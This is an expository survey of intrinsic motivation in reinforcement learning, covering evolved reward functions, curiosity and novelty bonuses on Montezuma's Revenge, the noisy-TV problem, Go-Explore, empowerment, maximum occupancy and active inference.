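A simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random, because it kept returning to places where its model wrongly predicted food. The best reward function put most of its weight on doing something the bird hadn't done recently, which led it to search the corridors in turn. Unlike the usual exploration bonus, this one never fades, and the bird needs it to last because the worm keeps moving.

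The example also shows why Singh and colleagues distinguish intrinsic rewards from shaping rewards, which are extra signals designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping rewards can speed up learning, but their influence disappears as the agent learns. The bird's problem was the policy that its faulty model computed as best for eating, so a reward that preserved that policy would not have helped for long.

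### Why only limited agents benefit

In all three experiments, a reward function that differed from fitness produced more fitness than fitness itself did when used as the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such a reward helps by compensating for the agent's limitations. To test this, they let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan, from zero to nine. The worm was never more than eight planning steps away.

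With a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward function. With a depth of eight or more, the fitness-based reward was optimal. At depths in between, the bonus for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, because it gave the bird a useful way to search when the worm lay beyond its planning horizon. At some depths, the bonus improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

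The best reward function depends on the agent's limitation. In another experiment, the bird's world contained a dark room where it couldn't tell two locations apart, so its model of that room was always wrong. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would come out on the other, and it ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function included a large penalty for visiting places the model predicted badly. With it, the bird walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as many as possible without going through the room. The same reward function worked well in another world, where a fan blew the bird off course.

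Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from a separate reward function. This follows largely from their definition of "unbounded", which lets the designer choose any rule for turning past experience into actions. One of those rules must already be the best for fitness.

Such an agent would still explore, but only when it expected exploring to increase its fitness. Its curiosity would be extrinsic by Ryan and Deci's definition, because it would be a means to something else. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly concluded that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about descendants, and that evolution gives animals a taste for food and sex because they lack that understanding.

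More time and faster computers would not make an agent unbounded in this sense. In the version where the bird couldn't see the worm, it could already plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't remember where it had looked. When Sorg and colleagues gave another agent that memory, it ate about 50% more worms than the bird with the best reward function. Given a long life, a Q-learning agent might eventually find the best policy from fitness-based rewards, but the meals it missed while learning would still lower its total fitness.

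### Barto's continuum

Barto bases his view of intrinsic motivation on these simulations. Every reward built into an animal is there because it helped the animal's ancestors reproduce. Eating and play are both rewarding because they predict reproductive success. Eating predicts it fairly directly and reliably, while the benefits of play come later, through a longer and less certain chain of causes. Barto therefore suggests that "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" are two ends of a continuum.

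Barto compares the evolution of reward functions to the learning of a value function. A backgammon program learns to assign a high value to an early move that makes winning more likely many turns later, although the move itself earns no reward. Evolution does something similar over generations, but it produces a primary reward rather than a learned prediction. Barto also compares intrinsic and extrinsic motivation to basic and applied research. Basic research often turns out to be useful, but a visitor to a laboratory might not be able to tell which kind the researchers were doing.

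Other researchers define intrinsic reward by its content. Oudeyer and Kaplan use comparisons of information, and Schmidhuber uses learning progress. Barto responds that evolution can build a reward only on features that stay the same over many generations, and that an animal's own memory and expectations are among the most constant of these. We should therefore expect many indirect rewards to involve novelty and surprise, even though neither is what makes them intrinsic.

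The simulations partly support him. The bonus for opening a box doesn't depend on comparing information, so it falls outside Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, yet it produces behaviour that looks like play. The dark room result is hard to reconcile with a single formula for curiosity. The playroom agent was rewarded when its predictions failed, while the bird did best when it was penalised for going where its predictions failed. Whether the reward or the penalty is useful depends on the agent and its world.

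But directness doesn't sort the examples well either. Singh and colleagues (2009) call the reward for drinking extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Opening a box that contains food comes one step before eating, while drinking only makes it possible to eat later, after a walk across the grid. Drinking should therefore be more intrinsic on the continuum. The labels seem to depend on whether the reward concerns a bodily need or handling an object.

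The continuum also has the odd consequence that the same reward can count as more or less intrinsic depending on the animal's environment. The bird's bonus for trying something new leads to food within a few steps, so it would count as fairly extrinsic. In an animal with plentiful food, the same bonus would count as more intrinsic, even if the animal computed it and behaved in exactly the same way. None of the experiments measured directness, so the continuum is an interpretation of their results. It is more convincing as an explanation of why animals have such rewards than as a way to classify them. An engineer building a curious robot will still need to define intrinsic rewards by their content.

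### Learning the reward function by gradient

Trying every reward function is practical only if each one is defined by a few numbers. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, had the agent improve its reward function in small steps during its lifetime. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to reward functions that are neural networks.

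These methods estimate how a small change in the reward function would change the policy, and how that change in the policy would affect success at the task. Suppose raising the reward for picking up a key by 0.1 would make the agent 2 percentage points more likely to pick it up, and each percentage point adds 0.5 to its average task score. The change would then add 1 point to the average score, so the method raises the reward for keys. Zheng and colleagues found that their learned rewards helped in all 15 Atari games they tried and in four of five simulated robot tasks.

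*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a 2019 follow-up, measures success by the agent's task reward over a lifetime of many episodes. This is closer to the original problem, because exploring in an early episode can now lead to more reward in a later one. The 2018 method works only for agents that learn a policy directly by gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a simpler update that works with any kind of reinforcement learning agent.

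Some researchers who use the framework want the reward to leave the agent's goal unchanged. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) adjust the intrinsic reward until it pushes the policy in the same direction as the task reward would. Their stated aim is a reward whose best policy is also best for the task, and they tested the method on a small version of the hunger and thirst task. The bird in the corridors needed a reward that favored a different policy, because its best plan for the task got it stuck.

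### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can use its knowledge of a task to write reward functions as computer code. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for simulated robots. In each round the language model writes 16 reward functions, some of them new, some cautious revisions and some combinations of earlier ones. The system trains a robot on each, scores the robot on the task, and keeps the five best reward functions found so far as examples for the next round. The task score serves as the measure of fitness for selecting reward functions, and the robot never learns from it directly.

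Chang and colleagues compared the results with those from reward functions written by the benchmark's human designers. On a scale where a bare reward for success scores 0 and the human-written rewards score 1, their system, R2E, averaged 2.49 over six tasks. Eureka, an earlier and influential system of the same kind, averaged 1.46. Much of R2E's lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward worked so badly that R2E scored about 8. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka, both still above the human-written rewards.

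The drawback is that every candidate requires a full training run. *EvoNav* (2026), a similar system for robot navigation, reduces the number of these runs. It screens candidates first with simple rules that need no training, then with approximate tests that need little compute, and trains complete policies only for the reward functions that pass both.

These systems solve the same two-level problem as Singh and colleagues did, but usually for one task at a time. Play and exploration became rewarding in the simulations because rewards were selected for being useful across many environments, and a search on a single task doesn't select for that. A reward function that measures how close a robot's hand is to a cabinet door is near the extrinsic end of Barto's continuum.

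### An evolved reward on an unfamiliar task

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, again searched for general drives and tested the result in environments the search had not included. The agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward signal was the fall in total drive. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted twelve numbers that set how much each need mattered, how much each event relieved it, and how fast it came back. The algorithm selected for success on two tasks that involve fetching a key and opening a door.

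The winning reward function gave the agent a reward for its first pickup, first drop and first use of a door or box in each episode. On a new task with several doors, agents that received this reward on top of the task reward averaged a 46% success rate over training, compared with 6% with a novelty bonus and under 1% with the task reward alone. Agents with a hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door averaged 77%.

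Metoyer then returned to one of the original tasks and added an action that set all four needs to zero. An agent could now collect nearly all the intrinsic reward in an episode without touching a key or a door. The average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% success rate of agents with no intrinsic reward. The search had never included such an action, so it could not reject reward functions that fail when one is available.

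## Game-playing agents paid for novelty

The playroom agent and the simulated birds acted in environments with few enough states to list. In the 2010s, researchers began training deep neural networks to act on raw images, and they also rewarded these agents for novelty and surprise. Their reason was mostly practical. An agent can't learn from a task reward it never receives, and in some video games an agent that explores at random almost never scores.

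### Why Montezuma's Revenge became the test

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump past an enemy and climb a third ladder to a golden key. DQN, a deep version of Q-learning that did well on many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

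DQN explores by taking a random action some fraction of the time, a method called ε-greedy. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note in *Go-Explore* that UCT, a powerful search algorithm, scores 0 even when it can plan inside the game's own emulator, because there are too many possible futures to search.

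The score therefore gives an agent almost no guidance, and researchers can measure exploration by counting the rooms the agent reaches. This made the game a natural test of artificial curiosity.

### Counting screens that never repeat

The oldest novelty bonus gives an agent a reward that shrinks each time it revisits a state, typically 1/√N after N visits. This bonus is useless on its own in a video game because the exact arrangement of pixels hardly ever recurs, so nearly every count stays at zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count.

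They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens so far. Seeing one screen also raises the probability of similar ones. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

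N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

If the probability rises from 2/100 to 3/101, the pseudo-count is 2 and the bonus is about 0.035. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, which has a pseudo-count of 0, and 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100.

The bonus is large when a single screen changes the model a lot, so it is related to Schmidhuber's reward for improvement. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of density models, 1/√N is at least as large as the information the model gains from the screen. But their model learns only which screens are common, not the order of events, and it does not predict what an action will do.

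Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points. The researchers also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested it on 60 Atari games. The agent failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to rewarding the agent for prediction error. They knew that noise attracts such an agent and that rewarding learning progress would avoid this, but they knew of no practical way to measure learning progress at this scale. Instead, they changed what the agent predicts. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will stay curious about leaves moving in the wind, even though the leaves don't affect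 it.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task pushes the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and gives it no reason to represent the leaves.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
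4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error.

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next image) − actual φ(next image)‖²

Here η (eta) sets the size of the reward. If η is 1, the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.2, 0.9), then the squared distance is 0.16 and the reward is half that, 0.08.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built with the shooting game Doom, where the only task reward came from reaching a goal. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent always learned the task, while the agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded fully in 66% of runs, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded. When the researchers filled 40% of the image with random noise in the 270-step version, the curious agent, which used learned features, still got a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting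 agent did much worse.

### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues found a simpler prediction task. They create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This target network f turns each screen x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the screens the agent sees:

intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network copies the first well on familiar kinds of screen and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. This method is called random network distillation, or RND. An ordinary forward model has to predict even random events, such as the result of a coin toss, but in RND the right answer depends only on the screen in front of the agent.

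On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One longer run visited all 24 rooms. When the bonus instead rewarded errors in predicting the next screen's random features, with the rest of the system unchanged, the agent scored only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next.

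RND reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The target's output for a given image is fixed, but static shows a new image every time, and the copying network can't have trained on all of them. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an RND agent in a maze could switch on a television showing fresh static, and it received its highest intrinsic reward when it did. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a milder effect with noise the agent couldn't influence. An RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal, and continued to do so after it had found the goal.

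### Playing without a score, and the television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether curiosity alone can produce skilled play. They trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward, and used the score only to evaluate them. Curious agents that used features learned from an inverse model outscored a random agent in 75% of the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a curious agent has a reason to keep the ball in play, because hitting bricks produces new patterns and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall.

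In some games, the curious agent did even worse than random play. The researchers suggest that its successes were partly due to game design, because designers use new things to see to lead players forward. A reward for novelty then matches the score fairly well. Household chores are not designed to offer novelty on the way to completion.

The same study carried out the familiar thought experiment about static. The agent started in one corner of a nine-room virtual maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with it, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

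The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe a stronger version of the problem, in which the agent goes to the television instead of looking for the goal.

Learned features did not reliably protect the agent here. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that they filter out things the agent can't affect, but this agent had a remote control, so the unpredictable channel changes resulted from its own actions.

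Savinov and colleagues' remedy is an agent that stores observations from the current episode. A network estimates whether the agent could reach the present view from any of them within a few steps. If so, the agent gets little or no bonus. A new television channel is always one step from the last, so switching channels soon stops earning a bonus, while reaching a distant room still earns one. In randomly generated mazes, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as one with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus. That other agent had learned to keep firing its gun because the shots made unpredictable pictures.

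### Bonuses compared within one agent

New bonuses tended to come with a better learning algorithm, more training or different test rules, which made it hard to tell what had raised the score. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) put several bonuses into the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames.

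On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the other versions consistently reached 2,500 points. The 2016 pseudo-count reached about 5,000, as good as any newer method. But on the other five games in the hard set, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On easier games, the pseudo-count usually lowered the score, and RND and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity at best matched the agent without a bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms.

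This is good evidence against a general benefit from novelty bonuses, but a less fair test of RND. The researchers tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge alone and left out techniques that had contributed to RND's original result. Burda and colleagues had also trained for nearly two billion frames. Even so, the original results were uneven: the bonus raised the average score on Venture from 0 to 1,859 but made little difference on Gravitar or Solaris, and the agent found no positive reward on Pitfall with or without it.

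### Remembering places and going back

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons why curious agents get stuck. They call the first one detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the west maze, then all of the east one. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but the path to it is now familiar and earns nothing. The agent's network may also have forgotten the route.

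The other, derailment, happens when an agent is trying to return to a promising place. Agents usually add random actions to what they have learned to discover something new. If a route takes 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it only 0.6% of the time. Even with a 1% chance of error per action, it fails almost two-thirds of the time.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in the first version, and treats screens that look the same at this scale as one "cell". It then repeats a short cycle:

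1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way, usually by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the actions that led to them, and keep the better route when it finds a second way to a known cell.

This produces a list of successful actions, which would fail if the game behaved slightly differently. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes while the game adds random disturbances. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resulting networks averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the cells recorded the player's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

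| Player of Montezuma's Revenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN, ε-greedy exploration | 0 |
| Bonus for forward-prediction error | 400 |
| Burda and colleagues' algorithm, no bonus | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-count bonus | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND bonus | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, cells with position and keys | 1,731,645 |

These are results from 2015 to 2021, under differing rules and amounts of training, so small gaps in the table mean little.

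A closer comparison used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. The arm earned a reward only for completing the task. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do this for all four shelves. A second agent received a count-based bonus using the same cells. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore, this agent had never earned the task reward. It received bonuses for touching the object but didn't learn to grasp it reliably.

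### How much the motive contributed

Both robot-arm agents used the same definition of a new place, so a better definition of novelty can't explain the difference. Go-Explore differed in having a record of where it had been and a way to get back. It still uses novelty, but to choose where to start rather than as a reward signal that a policy learns to maximise.

An ordinary novelty bonus has to mark a place as worth visiting and also, through the value function, draw the agent along the route there. It is bad at guiding the agent because it fades as the agent explores. Similarly, on a small scale, a memory of where it had looked helped the simulated bird that searched for worms more than the best reward function did.

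The comparison isn't entirely even, since Go-Explore could load a saved state while the agent with the bonus had to repeat every movement. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, so loading saved states can't fully explain the difference. However, that version used cells that recorded the player's position and keys.

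Planning is a separate problem. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish, the player must save two keys for the locked doors at the end, which means leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this because the bonus for saving a key was too small. A designer could raise that bonus, but would need to know in advance what the keys are for.

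### Twenty-four motives in one agent

The Atari experiments mostly used game scores to evaluate curiosity. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what an agent learns about its world while it has no task. The study compared 24 intrinsic rewards within one agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model from experience and then trains its policy on sequences the model generates.

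They sort the rewards into three families:

- **Curiosity** (nine rewards) covers prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress. It includes Pathak and colleagues' method, RND, and Disagreement, which trains five predictors and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ.
- **Entropy** (four) pays the agent for visiting states unlike those it has stored, even if it could have predicted them. Pseudo-counts, which weren't among the 24, are close to this family.
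- **Competency** (eleven) pays the agent for having a reliable effect. Some of these rewards measure empowerment, and others encourage a set of skills whose results are easy to tell apart.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit flies, uses the same three families and traces competency to Robert White's 1959 paper.

In each run, the agent first explored for the intrinsic reward alone. It recorded any task rewards it came across, and a separate network learned to predict them, but they did not affect its exploration or its world model. The researchers then trained a new policy for the task entirely inside the world model and tested it without any practice. In another test, the agent practised the task briefly first. They repeated most of the experiments with three kinds of world model. One learns by reconstructing what the agent sees, and the other two learn only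 to match or predict compressed features.

The tasks included 25 balance and movement problems for simulated bodies, and Craftax Classic, a game of gathering resources and making tools in which some achievements depend on earlier ones. On the movement problems, after a million steps of exploration, many of the intrinsic rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, after five million steps, the best intrinsic reward led to 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, while many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration.

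Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, scoring the worst 0 and the best 100. They then averaged the top four rewards in each family, using the world model that suited that family best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. Averaging only the top four somewhat favours curiosity and competency, because it excludes their weakest rewards but includes all four entropy rewards.

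Simple versions of curiosity often did as well as complicated ones. Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's own features improved performance after practice by an average of 17.7% of a task-trained agent's score. The gain was 12.8% with Pathak and colleagues' learned features, 19.8% with disagreement, and 18.0% and 10.7% with two more elaborate measures of uncertainty. An agent that already has a good world model may not need a second set of features for curiosity. But none of the environments contained anything like the television, so these results don't show that plain prediction error is now safe from noise.

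Two complicated methods did better still. Proto-RL, an entropy method that learns its own features, averaged 25.8%, and Never Give Up averaged 23.8%, compared with 20.1% for RND, on which it builds. Never Give Up multiplies two measures of novelty:

intrinsic reward = novelty within the episode × novelty over the agent's lifetime

The first factor compares a state with recent states, and the second, lifetime novelty, is RND's error, up to a limit. If a room's lifetime novelty is 2, the agent might receive a reward of 1 × 2 = 2 for entering, but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for stepping out and straight back in.

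With this reward and 500,000 steps of practice, the Craftax agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from nothing scored 5.9 after the same practice. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first agent had already spent five million steps exploring, so curiosity reduced the practice needed on the task without reducing the total experience. This is still valuable if one period of exploration can serve many tasks.

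Keller and colleagues attribute this result to memory, since Craftax requires an agent to connect events that are far apart. Their implementation makes that explanation less certain. The policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and during this training the first factor compares each state only with earlier states in the same sequence. The agent may have benefited from not repeating itself over a few seconds of play rather than from remembering a whole episode.

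The researchers also varied how long the task policy trained inside the world model before it began to practise. On a walking task, more of this training always helped. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 500,000 updates made the agent worse at learning from practice. They suspect that the world model simulated familiar situations well but was poor at simulating the unfamiliar ones the agent needed to reach next, so the policy became too specialised in the familiar ones.

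## Motives defined without a task reward, and a test of what they explore

Designers gave game-playing agents novelty bonuses mainly hoping that exploration would lead to a score. Other researchers leave the task out and start from a principle meant to explain behaviour in general. An agent might seek influence over its surroundings, variety in what it does, or observations that match its preferences and resolve its uncertainty. A designer can turn each of these principles into a number for an agent to maximise, though supporters often present them as alternatives to maximising reward. An agent that maximises this number perfectly may still miss something it could have learned.

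### Influence measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers had to invent and adjust a utility function for each new case. They proposed a single function for any agent with sensors and a body. It measures the most information the agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. The formula uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a choice among N equally likely outcomes is log₂ N, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

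I(actions; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | actions)

empowerment = the largest I(actions; outcome) over all ways of choosing the actions

I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

An agent on an empty five-by-five grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. From the central square, one action can take it to any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. On an edge it can reach four squares (2 bits), and in a corner three (1.58 bits). With two actions it can reach 13 squares from the centre (3.70 bits) but 6 from a corner (2.58 bits). An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

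Now suppose a fault sends the agent to one of the same five squares at random, whatever it does. The outcome is as uncertain as before, but knowing the action no longer reduces that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. For the same reason, this agent would be attracted to a remote control that selects the channel on a television but not to static on the screen.

The maximum in the formula only scores a state. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that the agent doesn't actually choose its actions in the way that achieves this maximum. The agent calculates the most informative way it could act from each state, then heads for the states with the highest scores. In the original definition, it considers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based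 Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action considered can depend on what has happened so far.

Empowerment fits easily into reinforcement learning. A designer could write the grid's 25 empowerment values in a table and reward the agent with the value of whichever square it enters. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as the result of a fixed function that ignores the agent's experience, so this reward would count as extrinsic. Empowerment looks more like curiosity when the agent has to estimate it from its own beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) calls this subjective empowerment, as opposed to the objective empowerment an agent has in principle. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door is locked underestimates its objective empowerment.

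None of this is an objection to Klyubin and colleagues, who proposed a more general utility function rather than a replacement for utility. But their function still depends on a designer's choices, such as what the agent can sense. If the agent on the grid could sense only whether it was touching a wall, no single action from the central square would change what it sensed. Its empowerment would be 0 there and higher next to a wall.

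### Variety of actions and states

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, go further and say that they abandon reward maximisation. On their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, and seeks food only because it needs energy to keep moving. The quantity it maximises is the expected value of:

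Σ γᵗ × [α × H(action at step t) + β × H(next state, given that action)]

Here α and β are weights and γ is the usual discount rate. Choosing unpredictably among many actions increases the total. If β is positive, acting where the results are unpredictable also increases it.

An agent that maximised only its immediate variety would behave randomly and soon die. But an agent that also counts future variety has a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has only one action, staying put, and so its entropy is zero from then on. Suppose a well-fed agent always has four actions and chooses among them at random, which gives 2 bits per step. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, its total is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. A starving agent also has four actions, but one leads to food and makes it well fed, and the other three lead to death. Under the best policy, the probability of each action is proportional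 to 2 raised to the discounted value of where it leads. That value is 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits for the food and 0 for each of the others, so the agent makes a fatal choice with probability 3/(2¹⁸ + 3), or about once in 87,000 times.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same shift in a simulated agent placed in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent roamed all four rooms when it had energy to spare and went almost straight to food when it didn't. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough random actions to give it the same lifespan, spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse that maximised variety circled in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

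The principle still fits the reward framework as computer scientists usually understand it. The formula is a discounted sum of numbers, the agent has a value function, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call each term an intrinsic reward. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that already includes a bonus for varied actions, and set the other reward to zero. The robot learned to walk, jump and spin.

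They do abandon the fixed reward function. They define an extrinsic reward as one that depends only on the state and action, and an intrinsic reward as one that also depends on the agent's policy or on how likely each transition is. A reward for entropy can make random behaviour the *only* best choice, but a fixed reward for each state and action can't, because some policy without any randomness is always among the best.

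*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* answers the objection that this is just another reward by arguing that it ranks above all the others, though the paper still calls it an "intrinsic reward". Without a single permanent objective, an animal with many competing rewards would need something to decide which one matters now, something else to settle that decision, and so on without end.

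*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that agents that maximise occupancy seem to pursue goals only because the division of the world into states and actions contains a hidden instinct for survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this instinct, and one of their results shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on it. If the agent is scored by how close its choices are to an even spread over the available actions, a state with four actions is worth no more than a state with one, so the agent wanders at random and doesn't avoid death. Because the occupancy objective depends on how actions are defined, adding a second button that does exactly what the first one does would make a room more attractive.

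### Preferred and informative observations

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, treats both perception and action as ways of reducing free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gives to what it observes. In perception, the agent changes its beliefs to fit its observations. In action, it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which Kiefer divides into two parts:

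expected free energy = expected surprise, given preferences − expected information gain

This surprise is measured against the agent's built-in probability distribution over observations, in which the ones it needs to survive are likely. For a fish, being out of water is surprising in this sense, however often it happens. This differs from the surprise that attracts a curious agent. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about what it cannot see.

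Suppose an agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and an empty feeder 0.1. Finding food has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and finding nothing has 3.32. A feeder that is certainly full has an expected free energy of 0.15. A feeder with an even chance of being full has an average surprise of 1.74, but a visit resolves one bit of uncertainty, so its expected free energy is 0.74. The agent chooses the lower value and goes to the full feeder. If its preferences were only 0.6 and 0.4, the expected free energy would be 0.74 for the full feeder and 0.03 for the uncertain one, so it would visit the uncertain one.

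A designer can reproduce this choice with a reward signal equal to the logarithm of the preferred probability plus the information gained, provided the agent's beliefs count as part of its state. Kiefer concedes that in computer models the preferences work much like an ordinary hand-written reward. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) puts expected free energy into the standard recursive equation for a discounted value function and solves it with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that, with discounting and no randomness in the environment, the version of the agent they tested is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead.

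Kiefer answers that preferences need not be a separate part of the theory. In some versions, the agent prefers whatever its general model of the world predicts, before it considers any particular action. Information gain follows from the same quantity as the preferences, so curiosity isn't an added bonus either. Defenders also think the theory covers empowerment. *Active Inference* reports that subjective empowerment rises as an agent explores to reduce free energy, so a designer need not add it as a goal. These are arguments for a more unified theory, but they don't show that active inference produces choices that no reward could produce.

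### The three principles in one small world

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared all three on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and the agent could store at most 30. The food appeared and disappeared at random, and the agent had to visit a corner to see whether it had any.

The agent that maximised occupancy travelled back and forth between the corners. The active inference agent settled by one of them, where it could eat and make reliable observations. The empowered agent also stayed near one corner, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because empowerment has no recursive equation like the one for a value function. The agent has to consider every sequence of actions from every state, and with five actions there are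 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps.

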